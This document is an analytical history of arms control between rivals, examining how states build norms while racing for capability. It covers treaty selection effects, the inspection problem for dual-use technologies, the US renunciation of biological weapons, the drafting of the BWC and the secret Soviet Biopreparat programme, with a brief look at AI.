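# How rival powers have built norms while racing for capability: biological weapons, cyber operations and AI

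## How norm-building and capability racing can coexist, and how to test for restraint

Arms control is cooperation between states that might fight each other. They agree to limit how many weapons they hold, where they station them or how they use them, to try to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Such agreements are not common. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

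Rivals who agree on limits rarely stop competing. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles through the 1970s while both arsenals grew. Much the same has happened with technologies with everyday civilian uses. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans weapons that draw on the same science as vaccines. At the United Nations, governments that hack one another have agreed on standards for conduct in cyberspace. China and the United States have discussed the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in shared forums since 2023, while each tries to build more capable AI than the other.

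People disagree about the value of taking part in norm-building. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, dismisses the idea that hostile powers will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims, and complains that Washington keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Others point out that states keep most of the treaties they sign. Both claims can be true without showing whether taking part changed what a state did.

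A norm is a shared standard of what states should or should not do, whether set out in a binding treaty or only in a joint statement. A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes, often with the same people, equipment and knowledge. Capability racing means building a capability to match or outdo a rival. A state shows restraint only if it forgoes something it would otherwise have done because of a norm, an agreement or the talks around it, so a country that never wanted a weapon does not show restraint by not building one.

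### What taking part can do

Joining a negotiation may restrain a state. Optimists about the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose case appears in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, say that it reduces uncertainty about what other countries are doing, which makes cheating costlier, and that domestic politics helps to keep members in line. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

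Or joining may only reveal that the state was already willing. Its signature then tells others something useful about its plans without altering them.

Participation in a treaty can also hide a programme that breaks it. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped the size of warships, but Japan built a cruiser, the *Atago*, that exceeded its announced size by 20%. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes this as one of several deliberate violations.

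Finally, a rule can shift effort to whatever it still allows. The first US–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers but left both sides largely free to improve the missiles. Its successor, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues estimate that it still allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%.

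A single agreement can do several of these things, partly because the officials behind it want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how this happened with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against incoming missiles. President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, thought that American electronics would eventually produce far better defences than anything the Soviets could build, and wanted a dozen sites. In August 1969 the first phase passed the Senate only on the vice president's casting vote. Laird and his deputy concluded that Congress would not fund the rest any time soon, and began to favour a strict treaty, which would hold the Soviets to whatever level of defences Congress would fund. The State Department also wanted strict limits, but because it thought missile defences were dangerous whichever country built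 them.

The treaty gave something to both camps in the American government, allowing norm-building and racing to coexist without anyone breaking its terms. Each side could have two sites, later one, and research short of testing stayed legal. Either party could withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. The State Department saw the treaty as a lasting limit on a destabilising weapon, and the Pentagon saw it as a way to hold off Soviet deployment while American research continued.

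### The selection problem

In the 1990s, scholars often called the managerial school noticed that states generally comply with their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that most breaches come from vague wording or weak administration. Downs and colleagues thought the evidence didn't justify this conclusion, and used a story about school orchestras to explain why.

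States choose which treaties to join, so a clean record of compliance may mean only that they joined agreements that require what they already meant to do. This is a selection effect. A school board member would run into the same problem if she tried to learn whether cutting rehearsals had done harm by counting mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that had kept its music budget. If she found few mistakes in either place, she couldn't conclude that rehearsals are useless, because her district's orchestra may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

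A compliance record doesn't measure a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Because nobody can observe what states would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or by extending the earlier year-to-year trend. By this standard, much arms control looks shallow. So does the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, because most of the cuts in emissions came before states had ratified it.

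Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5% survives if each side can punish a breach for two periods. Even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. They acknowledge that the missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War fit this pattern poorly, since they were deep and had little enforcement behind them. But the depth of those reductions is measured against the earlier conduct of a Soviet system that was by then disappearing.

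Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the suspicion statistically, using a commitment unrelated to weapons. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70% to 31% around four years before they signed. Comparing signatories with other states therefore cannot isolate the effect of signing, because the two groups already differed beforehand.

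An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Once von Stein allowed for unmeasured causes of both signing and complying, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, the effect was 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and close to nothing after that. On this reading, the treaty mainly screens out governments that would not comply, because joining is demanding enough to deter them. If the conditions that led a state to sign later change, its signature does little to keep it complying.

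Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government may sign in good faith and later face a temptation it did not foresee. Because it has staked its reputation, it will try harder to resist than a government that made no promise. Compliance before signing also doesn't prove that the treaty had no effect, since a state may change its behavior because it is preparing to sign.

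They also objected to the statistics. They paired signatories with non-signatories that had similar histories of restriction and similar economies, instead of modelling the unmeasured causes, and found matches for between 42 and 47 of 66 cases. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The range of uncertainty is wide (3.9 to 43.1 points), and matching can't correct for the unmeasured causes that worried von Stein. Still, both sides find some constraint in the first year, though they disagree about how much there is and how long it lasts.

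It is doubtful how far this applies to weapons. Banks and traders notice currency restrictions almost at once, so a government that breaks its word damages its reputation, but a weapons breach that stays secret does no such damage. Statistical studies also disagree about the NPT's effect, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises the possibility that the data can never isolate it. Most of the evidence on weapons has to come from the histories of particular programmes.

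### Why inspection is hard to agree on

If rivals let each other inspect for secret cheating, both could save the cost of the race without having to trust each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this seldom happens because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that what they learn endangers the state they inspect.

They set this out as a bargaining game in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches. Without outside inspectors, a deal can hold only if

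δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance λ that a secret effort produces the weapon, times the gain G from having it, minus the cost k of trying. On the left, S is the value the deal creates for the two sides together, which the cheat stands to lose. The bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the weapon appears or because the effort fails and the other side still detects it, which happens with probability τ when an effort fails. The factor δ discounts the future. When satellites and spies cannot raise τ far enough, the state that might arm has to let inspectors in.

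If inspectors could see only the forbidden activity, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same consequences as if it had armed openly without a deal, so the other side would risk nothing by signing. In practice, inspectors also see other things, such as how strong a base's defences are or which officers might join a coup. Beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

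An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose a deal is worth 8 to each side, and a state that cheats gains 10 whether or not it is caught, but loses 40 if it is. Cheating is then worth 10 − 40p on average, where p is the probability of detection, so it is no longer worthwhile once p reaches 25%. Where military work happens at separate sites, the access needed to reach 25% exposes secrets worth 4, so the inspected state still comes out 4 ahead and the deal holds. Where military work shares buildings and staff with civilian industry, reaching 25% requires much wider access and exposes secrets worth 15. The state would be 7 worse off than with no deal, so it refuses. If lighter inspections exposed secrets worth only 5 but caught one cheat in ten, cheating would still be worth 6, and the other side would have no reason to sign.

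Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest historical case in Coe and Vaynman. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard, but wider limits on armies and aircraft failed.

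The theory explains less about what governments want. Coe and Vaynman attribute domestic quarrels over arms control largely to the inspection problem, since hawks object when monitoring is too weak to reassure them. That account fits the ABM Treaty poorly, because the Pentagon changed its position in response to a near-defeat in the Senate.

### Two properties of a dual-use technology

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology "dual-use" does not by itself predict whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) divide dual use into two properties, one for each half of the inspection problem.

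One property is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the two uses need different development and production, how states deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the closer inspectors have to look. The other property is integration, or how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. A cheap technology with many uses is used widely in both, so inspecting it exposes more military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

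Vaynman and Volpe applied the scheme to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. The combinations turned out roughly as follows.

| Technology | Uses easy to tell apart? | Widely integrated? | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | Yes | No | Limits on missiles, at first without on-site inspection |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
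| Naval vessels | Yes | Yes | Limits that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| Cyber weapons; biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | Almost nothing, apart from the BWC |

Rockets are the most persuasive case, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and agreements followed. Relations between the superpowers had also shifted by then, but US intelligence estimates show that analysts had become able to tell the two kinds of rocket apart.

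Vaynman and Volpe place technologies in a "dead zone" for arms control when their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and they are widely integrated. The BWC is the only arms control agreement they find there, and they count it as support for their theory because states have no good way to verify it. That is a little generous, since the theory was supposed to explain when states reach agreements. The BWC does show that states will sign a ban they cannot verify, which makes what they do after signing the interesting question.

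They expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. Signs of military use would be deep inside the software, and governments would be reluctant to show it to a rival because their armed forces and industries use the same systems. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability for such technologies. A rule against attacking certain targets, for example, requires no laboratory inspections. But others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

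### Four tests of restraint

Signing an agreement and continuing to build capability are therefore both weak evidence of whether a state is exercising restraint. Four tests help distinguish a state that changed course from one that only took part in norm-building.

1. Did the state give up something it valued? Abandoning a weapon that its own generals consider useless costs it little. Signs of a real concession include resistance from the officials who lost by it, and the closure of facilities that worked.

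2. Did its conduct depart from its earlier trend? The baseline should come from the years before the talks began, not from the day of signature, because a state may start to comply while it is still negotiating.

3. Did the change outlast the pressure that produced it? A threat of sanctions or an approaching summit can buy a pause. The harder case comes when the threat has gone, or when a new leader sees less reason to comply.

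4. Did the activity move to a permitted or hidden substitute? After a limit on launchers, this means counting warheads, and after a ban on a weapon it means looking at the research that remains legal. A hidden substitute is the most difficult to rule out, and a state that appears to pass may do so only until a defector talks or an archive opens.

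## The United States gives up biological weapons and helps write the treaty, 1969–1975

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things produce) to spread disease. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war but left states free to develop and store them. The United States, which had not ratified the Protocol, ran an offensive programme from 1943 until President Richard Nixon renounced it in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature more than two years later. Most of the memoranda behind Nixon's decision are now public, and they show fairly precisely what each part of the government thought it was giving up.

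### The programme in 1969

The army researched biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland and produced them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The programme was small by Pentagon standards. General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), told Nixon that agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. Research, development and testing made up 80% of the programme, and the stockpile amounted to pounds rather than tons. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the meeting.

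Wheeler's description fits the anthrax, of which the United States held 220 pounds, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). It doesn't fit the anti-crop weapons, which decayed in storage. National Security Council (NSC) staff reported that replenishing the wheat rust, a fungus, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article, puts the programme's budget at $300 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's internal figure of about $20 million for biological research and development in 1970.

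According to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days.

### Nixon's review

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary whose retreat on missile defences helped produce the ABM Treaty, also prompted this review. On 30 April 1969 he told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the country's chemical and biological programmes and its "public posture" on them. Four weeks later, Kissinger ordered the review in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969).

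By October officials had narrowed the choices on biological weapons to four. The United States could keep a full range of weapons, keep only incapacitating ones (which make people ill but seldom kill them), do research for both offence and defence, or do research for defence alone. Laird's office recommended the last option, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed.

The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record Kissinger questioning the Chiefs' representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, on 30 October. Vannoy wanted to keep everything. He argued that under a strict nuclear agreement, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological capability that it could not match. Incapacitating weapons might also help capture an island, since one caused a high fever lasting a week or more. But he acknowledged that the country had no militarily significant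 quantity of lethal agents, and the CIA's representative had no information on Soviet exercises with biological weapons.

The officials had more trouble separating defensive research from offensive research. Vannoy said the military needed offensive weapons to test its defences, and agreed when Kissinger asked whether purely defensive research would then be pointless. A Pentagon official said the line was hard to draw. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, thought one could generally separate the two by leaving out engineering development, the work that allows quick production. They did not settle the question, which came up again in both Nixon's order and the treaty.

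By the time the full NSC met on 18 November, the Chiefs' opposition had softened. Wheeler warned that Pine Bluff would take two to three years to reactivate if it closed, but later said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence. Laird said that biological weapons had no value as a deterrent. He wanted to separate them from chemical weapons, which he thought the country needed, because people who opposed one also opposed the other.

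Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The United States renounced all biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating, and would confine itself to defensive research. He asked the Pentagon for a plan to dispose of the stocks. His classified order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), included an exception missing from the public statement, which let scientists study the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where necessary to work out a defence.

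Neither document dealt with toxins, which come from living things but don't reproduce or spread from person to person, so it was unclear whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons. The United States had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin that incapacitates. Kissinger's staff and Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, preferred to count toxins as chemicals, which would have left room to keep them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of stockpiling toxins however they were made. On 20 February 1970 Nixon overrode the Chiefs and renounced toxin weapons, whether they came from bacteria or from chemical synthesis.

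In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy the stocks and halve the research budget to $10 million a year. Under the plan, the civilian health department would take over the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The most common explanation is that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones, and the documents support it well. NSC staff found that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility." Their effects were hard to predict or contain, and the agents were probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They would also be of little use for retaliation. DuBridge pointed out that an attack might take two weeks to become apparent, and that a reply in kind might take two more.

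Outside scientists had reached similar conclusions. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent his former colleague Kissinger studies on the weapons' risks and limited usefulness. Papers in the Meselson Archive describe a gathering of experts in Massachusetts who thought biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. The group was interested in a proposal by James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the UN, that the United States announce a ban unilaterally.

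The weapons might still have worked. Vannoy thought they would be highly effective against civilians, and another official at the October meeting mentioned experiments suggesting that they would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. A country without nuclear weapons might have found them far more attractive than the United States did.

A second explanation is that Washington wanted to discourage poorer states from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could develop biological weapons before nuclear ones, and a nuclear power had an obvious interest in preventing their spread. But Kissinger did not include this argument when he gave Nixon the case for and against keeping biological weapons, so discouraging poorer states looks more like a benefit of the decision than a reason for it.

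The role of protest is better documented. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and critics often treated these as part of the same problem as germ weapons. Laird asked for the review because he expected the criticism to grow. Nixon's order gave the critics little on Vietnam itself, since it expressly allowed both tear gas and herbicides. Laird wanted to give up biological weapons partly to protect chemical ones, but this did not work very well. Mauroni thinks Congress continued to lump the two together, which made it harder to modernise the chemical arsenal.

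Nixon also wanted credit for a diplomatic success. He told the NSC that public relations were very important and asked for a statement showing "the right leadership." The U.S. ambassador to the UN warned in a letter that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled position, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the State Department's guide to the declassified papers. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

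The United States gave up little by renouncing weapons of low military value, but their low value alone had not ended the programme, and no administration had reviewed the policy in more than 15 years. The question came up in 1969 because of protest. Nixon could have let the programme shrink, and Kissinger remarked that October that its low priority was already "a form of tacit arms control." Nixon instead renounced the weapons publicly and completely because he wanted credit for doing so.

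### From the British draft to a US–Soviet text

In 1968 Britain proposed that governments negotiate on biological weapons before chemical weapons. On 10 July 1969 its disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would ban the production and possession of biological weapons as well as their use. He told Parliament about the draft the same day (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

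This draft became part of Nixon's review before he had decided anything. NSC staff noted that the United States could support it only by limiting itself to defensive research. Vannoy and the CIA agreed that without on-site inspection they could not tell whether another country had a production capability, and Kissinger asked whether intrusive inspections would bother the United States too. A State Department official replied that there would be "complications." But another thought that verification would matter less if the United States had already given up everything but research, and that it could then argue for a treaty on the basis of what it would gain. Kissinger liked this argument, and observed that other governments might not know that the United States had already adopted the position on its own.

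The Soviet Union opposed the British approach and wanted one treaty to cover both biological and chemical weapons. According to a paper in the National Library of Medicine, communist and non-aligned countries often argued that a ban on biological weapons alone would seem to accept chemical ones. The Soviet Union and its allies were still promoting a combined treaty at the United Nations in 1970, but in March 1971 they put forward a draft on biological weapons only.

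Soviet records on the reversal remain closed, so any account of the motives is partly guesswork. Suresh (2025), in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*, describes it as part of a diplomatic strategy by a government that did not intend to comply. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Moscow decided in roughly the same years to build a large new programme in secret. A treaty without inspectors would have suited such a plan, because it would bind the Americans to a renunciation they had already made and leave Soviet laboratories closed to outsiders. Moscow may also have wanted an agreement for its own sake while relations with Washington were improving.

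The superpowers then wrote the final text between them. Newspapers reported a joint draft on 5 August 1971. According to the headlines in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*, Britain refused the next day to sponsor the draft, and within a week was trying to improve it. Britain recovered at least one of its ideas, a promise of help for a country attacked with biological weapons. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) recounts that this promise had been dropped from the draft but was restored shortly before the talks ended.

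Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, told the U.S. House of Representatives in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the US–Soviet text removed two key British provisions, a ban on research and on-site verification. But Kissinger had told Nixon in November 1969 that the British draft contained no on-site verification and relied on UN bodies to investigate alleged violations, so the superpowers may have removed a way of investigating complaints rather than a system of routine inspections. That was still a loss, because UN investigations would have given someone other than the superpowers a role in establishing the facts.

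The research ban was awkward for Washington as well as Moscow. In October 1969 Kissinger asked whether the British draft would let the United States do offensive research for defensive purposes, and was told it would not. A month later Nixon's order allowed that kind of research. Suresh notes that the United States resisted limits on its biodefence work during the negotiations.

| | British draft, 1969 | Nixon's order, November 1969 | Final treaty, 1972 |
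|---|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned | Renounced | Left mainly to the Geneva Protocol |
| Weapons | Production and possession banned | Stocks to be disposed of | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer banned |
| Research | Offensive research banned, even for defence | Allowed for defence, including offensive aspects | Not mentioned in the ban |
| Checks by others | UN investigation of alleged violations | None | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council |

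### What the treaty prohibits

Article I prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It uses this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but it may not keep the same strain without a peaceful reason or in larger quantities than its work could need. A second clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use these agents for hostile purposes.

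The test doesn't go out of date, because it covers even organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. Its weakness is that an outsider has to judge intentions. A military laboratory that grows a more dangerous strain may say truthfully that it wants to know whether existing vaccines would work, but a laboratory developing a weapon could say the same. Looking for engineering work, as McRae suggests, would help an inspector tell them apart, but the treaty provides no inspectors. American biodefence projects later raised this difficulty in practice.

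A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Soviet Union and the United States, which wrote the text, each had a veto there and could block an inquiry into themselves or their allies. Suresh attributes the absence of stronger checks to Soviet fears that American inspectors would be spies and American fears that a hidden Soviet programme would escape detection even with inspections. Together, these fears make up the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

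The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, after 22 states had ratified it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. U.S. State Department historians note that the Senate approved neither the BWC nor the Geneva Protocol during Nixon's first term.

### The CIA's toxins

In September 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church held three days of hearings on poisons that the CIA had kept despite Nixon's orders. An inventory of one CIA building included 100 grams of anthrax, and other papers listed shellfish toxin. Wampler also names smallpox, salmonella and botulinum among the agents the CIA held. The CIA had worked with Fort Detrick from 1952 to 1970 and had stockpiled agents for use in assassinations. The best-known target was Fidel Castro of Cuba.

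On paper, Nixon's November 1969 order should have bound the whole government. It went to the CIA's director, Richard Helms, among others, but his only task under it was to keep watching other countries' programmes. The defence secretary was to recommend what to do with the stocks, both under this order and under the toxin order three months later. No one was assigned to check whether the CIA held any.

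The quantities were small beside the military programme's. A hundred grams, though still dangerous, is about a thousandth of the anthrax on the Pentagon's destruction list. The CIA had also more clearly broken Nixon's order than the BWC, which gave its members nine months from March 1975 to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Still, foreign governments had little reason to accept American assurances at face value if one agency could keep forbidden poisons for five years under a president who had publicly renounced them. Wampler thinks that such revelations, together with a defensive programme that left room for offensive research, led the Soviets to suspect that the United States had never stopped.

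### The American record against the four tests

The United States made a real but modest sacrifice when it gave up biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs argued for keeping them, and the country closed a working plant that would take years to replace. But even Wheeler did not fight hard for the programme, and Laird thought ending it would help save a chemical arsenal he cared about much more.

A programme that had grown for a quarter of a century lost its weapons, its factory and half of its research budget within about three years. The BWC cannot have caused this, because Nixon acted before its text existed. American compliance afterwards is close to a textbook case of the selection effect, since the treaty required what the United States had already decided to do. The negotiations may have contributed a little, because the British draft was under discussion during the review and gave officials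 a reason to prefer the one option compatible with it. But the military and political arguments would probably have led to the same decision without the draft.

Chemical weapons are a useful comparison when asking whether the US decision to give up biological weapons outlasted the political pressure behind it. Nixon kept chemical weapons, and no treaty then banned their possession. In the 1980s, long after the Vietnam protests had ended, President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to let production resume. The United States did not go back to making biological weapons, even though by then it suspected the Soviet Union of violating the BWC. The BWC may have helped, because a president could not reverse Nixon's policy just by signing a new order, but would have had to break or leave the treaty. However, the military had wanted chemical weapons more than biological ones from the start, so the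 comparison can't separate the effect of the treaty from that of low demand.

Some of the activity moved elsewhere. The CIA's small, hidden stock was one substitute, and defensive research was a legal one that could preserve some of the same knowledge. At the November meeting, Nixon suggested moving some programmes to the health department, where he said it would be possible to "still get all the information you need."

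## The Soviet weapons programme inside the treaty, 1971–1996

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972 and, when it ratified the treaty in 1975, said it had no biological weapons. But it had worked on them since 1928 and, shortly before signing, had approved a much larger programme, which continued until at least 1992.

Historians know far less about that decision than about Nixon's, because Russia has never opened the relevant archives. The fullest history, published by Leitenberg and Zilinskas in 2012, relies on interviews with about a dozen scientists from the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. None of them was cleared to know what Soviet leaders discussed. Some internal papers reached the West in the collection of Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, but they start in 1986. Accounts of how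 the programme began therefore rest on testimony from defectors and other witnesses, often second-hand, while documents support the account of the later concealment.

### How the programme grew

Soviet biology was weak in the 1960s. Until 1964 the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected mainstream genetics, and had banned biologists from teaching it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist still in his thirties, wanted money to catch up with Western work on altering genes. By the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

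Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum but, as Zilinskas recounts, had learned roughly what it contained from friends at the Academy of Sciences.

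Ovchinnikov's ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the biological programme since the 1950s. In the late 1960s Smirnov had to defend the programme against officers who thought it produced nothing useful and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. A similar argument helped end the American programme, but there the defence secretary had wanted a review, and civilian agencies took part in it. The Politburo left most military questions to the Defence Ministry, where the programme had its strongest advocate.

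Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. Zilinskas describes a secret order from the same year that gave military biotechnology high priority and called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, to carry out much of the work behind a civilian front. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), by the British inspector David Kelly, dates Biopreparat to 1973, so the organisation may have been set up some time after the order. On both Leitenberg's and Zilinskas's accounts, the Soviet Union had decided to expand before it signed the BWC, and probably while its diplomats were still negotiating the text.

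### Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry

Biopreparat looked like part of the Soviet drug industry, and some of its work was civilian. It answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which Smirnov headed until 1985. The VPK, a commission that oversaw all Soviet weapons development, helped keep the programme supplied. Leitenberg describes this structure in 2013 slides for CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

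| Body | Part in the programme | Sites in Leitenberg's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry | Overall direction, military research, production and open-air testing | Three main institutes, a medical academy and an island test site |
| Biopreparat | Research and development under a civilian front, with standby factories | Five main sites and 40 others |
| Agriculture Ministry | Weapons against livestock and crops | Five institutes and several standby factories |
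| Health Ministry | Supporting research | The national network of anti-plague institutes |

Estimates of the programme's size differ because they include different kinds of facilities. A year after the slides, Leitenberg testified that all four bodies had only 40 to 50 facilities between them, about as many as he had listed for Biopreparat alone. A count is lower if it excludes factories that would have switched to making weapons only when war threatened, and higher if it includes every institute that did some research for the military.

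Staff are even harder to count. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) puts the workforce at "tens of thousands" at its peak. But at one large Biopreparat institute, in the Siberian town of Koltsovo, only 30 of the 4,200 employees held the clearance for people officially told that the work was offensive. Almost any count of weapons scientists there between 30 and 4,200 could be defended. The clearance is also a poor guide to who knew, since one senior Biopreparat scientist scoffed that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for.

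The programme used different cover stories for outsiders and staff. An institute's neighbours were told that it did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. Most of the staff were told that they were developing defences against biological attack, and only a few were told that they were working on weapons. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the BWC. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the treaty article containing the ban.

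Biopreparat's research added little to the Soviet arsenal. The Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic about the new approach and kept using older methods alongside it. In 1990 the ministry's stockpile still consisted entirely of older weapons, and the first products of the new research were only just ready. Kelly places Biopreparat at the edge of the programme, as a source of expertise and respectability for military laboratories that no outsider has seen. Most of the defectors and witnesses came from Biopreparat, so outsiders know much more about it than about the military laboratories.

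### Why Moscow expanded as it signed

Soviet officials may have believed that the United States was cheating. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that they had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that the United States was turning into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

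American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to add that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the Americans, passed on some of the disinformation. He connects the disinformation with a Soviet decision to step up the work in January 1973.

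In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and thought it might have led the Soviets to expand anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the BWC. Both could be true, since false reports might have enlarged one part of a programme that was going ahead anyway. Leitenberg's evidence is that the party documents never mention the deception and that none of his informants had heard of it. This evidence is fairly weak, because the documents begin 15 years too late and the informants were too junior. Stronger evidence is that the programme was already four decades old and its advocates had their own reasons to expand it.

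Zilinskas adds that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen reports that the Americans really had ended their biological weapons programme. But military intelligence regularly exaggerated American capabilities to help generals win funding, and few people in Moscow could have contradicted it. Some officials probably believed these exaggerated reports, while others found them useful.

The witnesses' accounts best support competition for money as the explanation. Nearly all the former weapons scientists named Ovchinnikov as the man who won over the leadership, and several said that he had no personal interest in weapons. He supposedly complained that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but it fits the government's decision in 1974 to issue a second, civilian decree promoting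 biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

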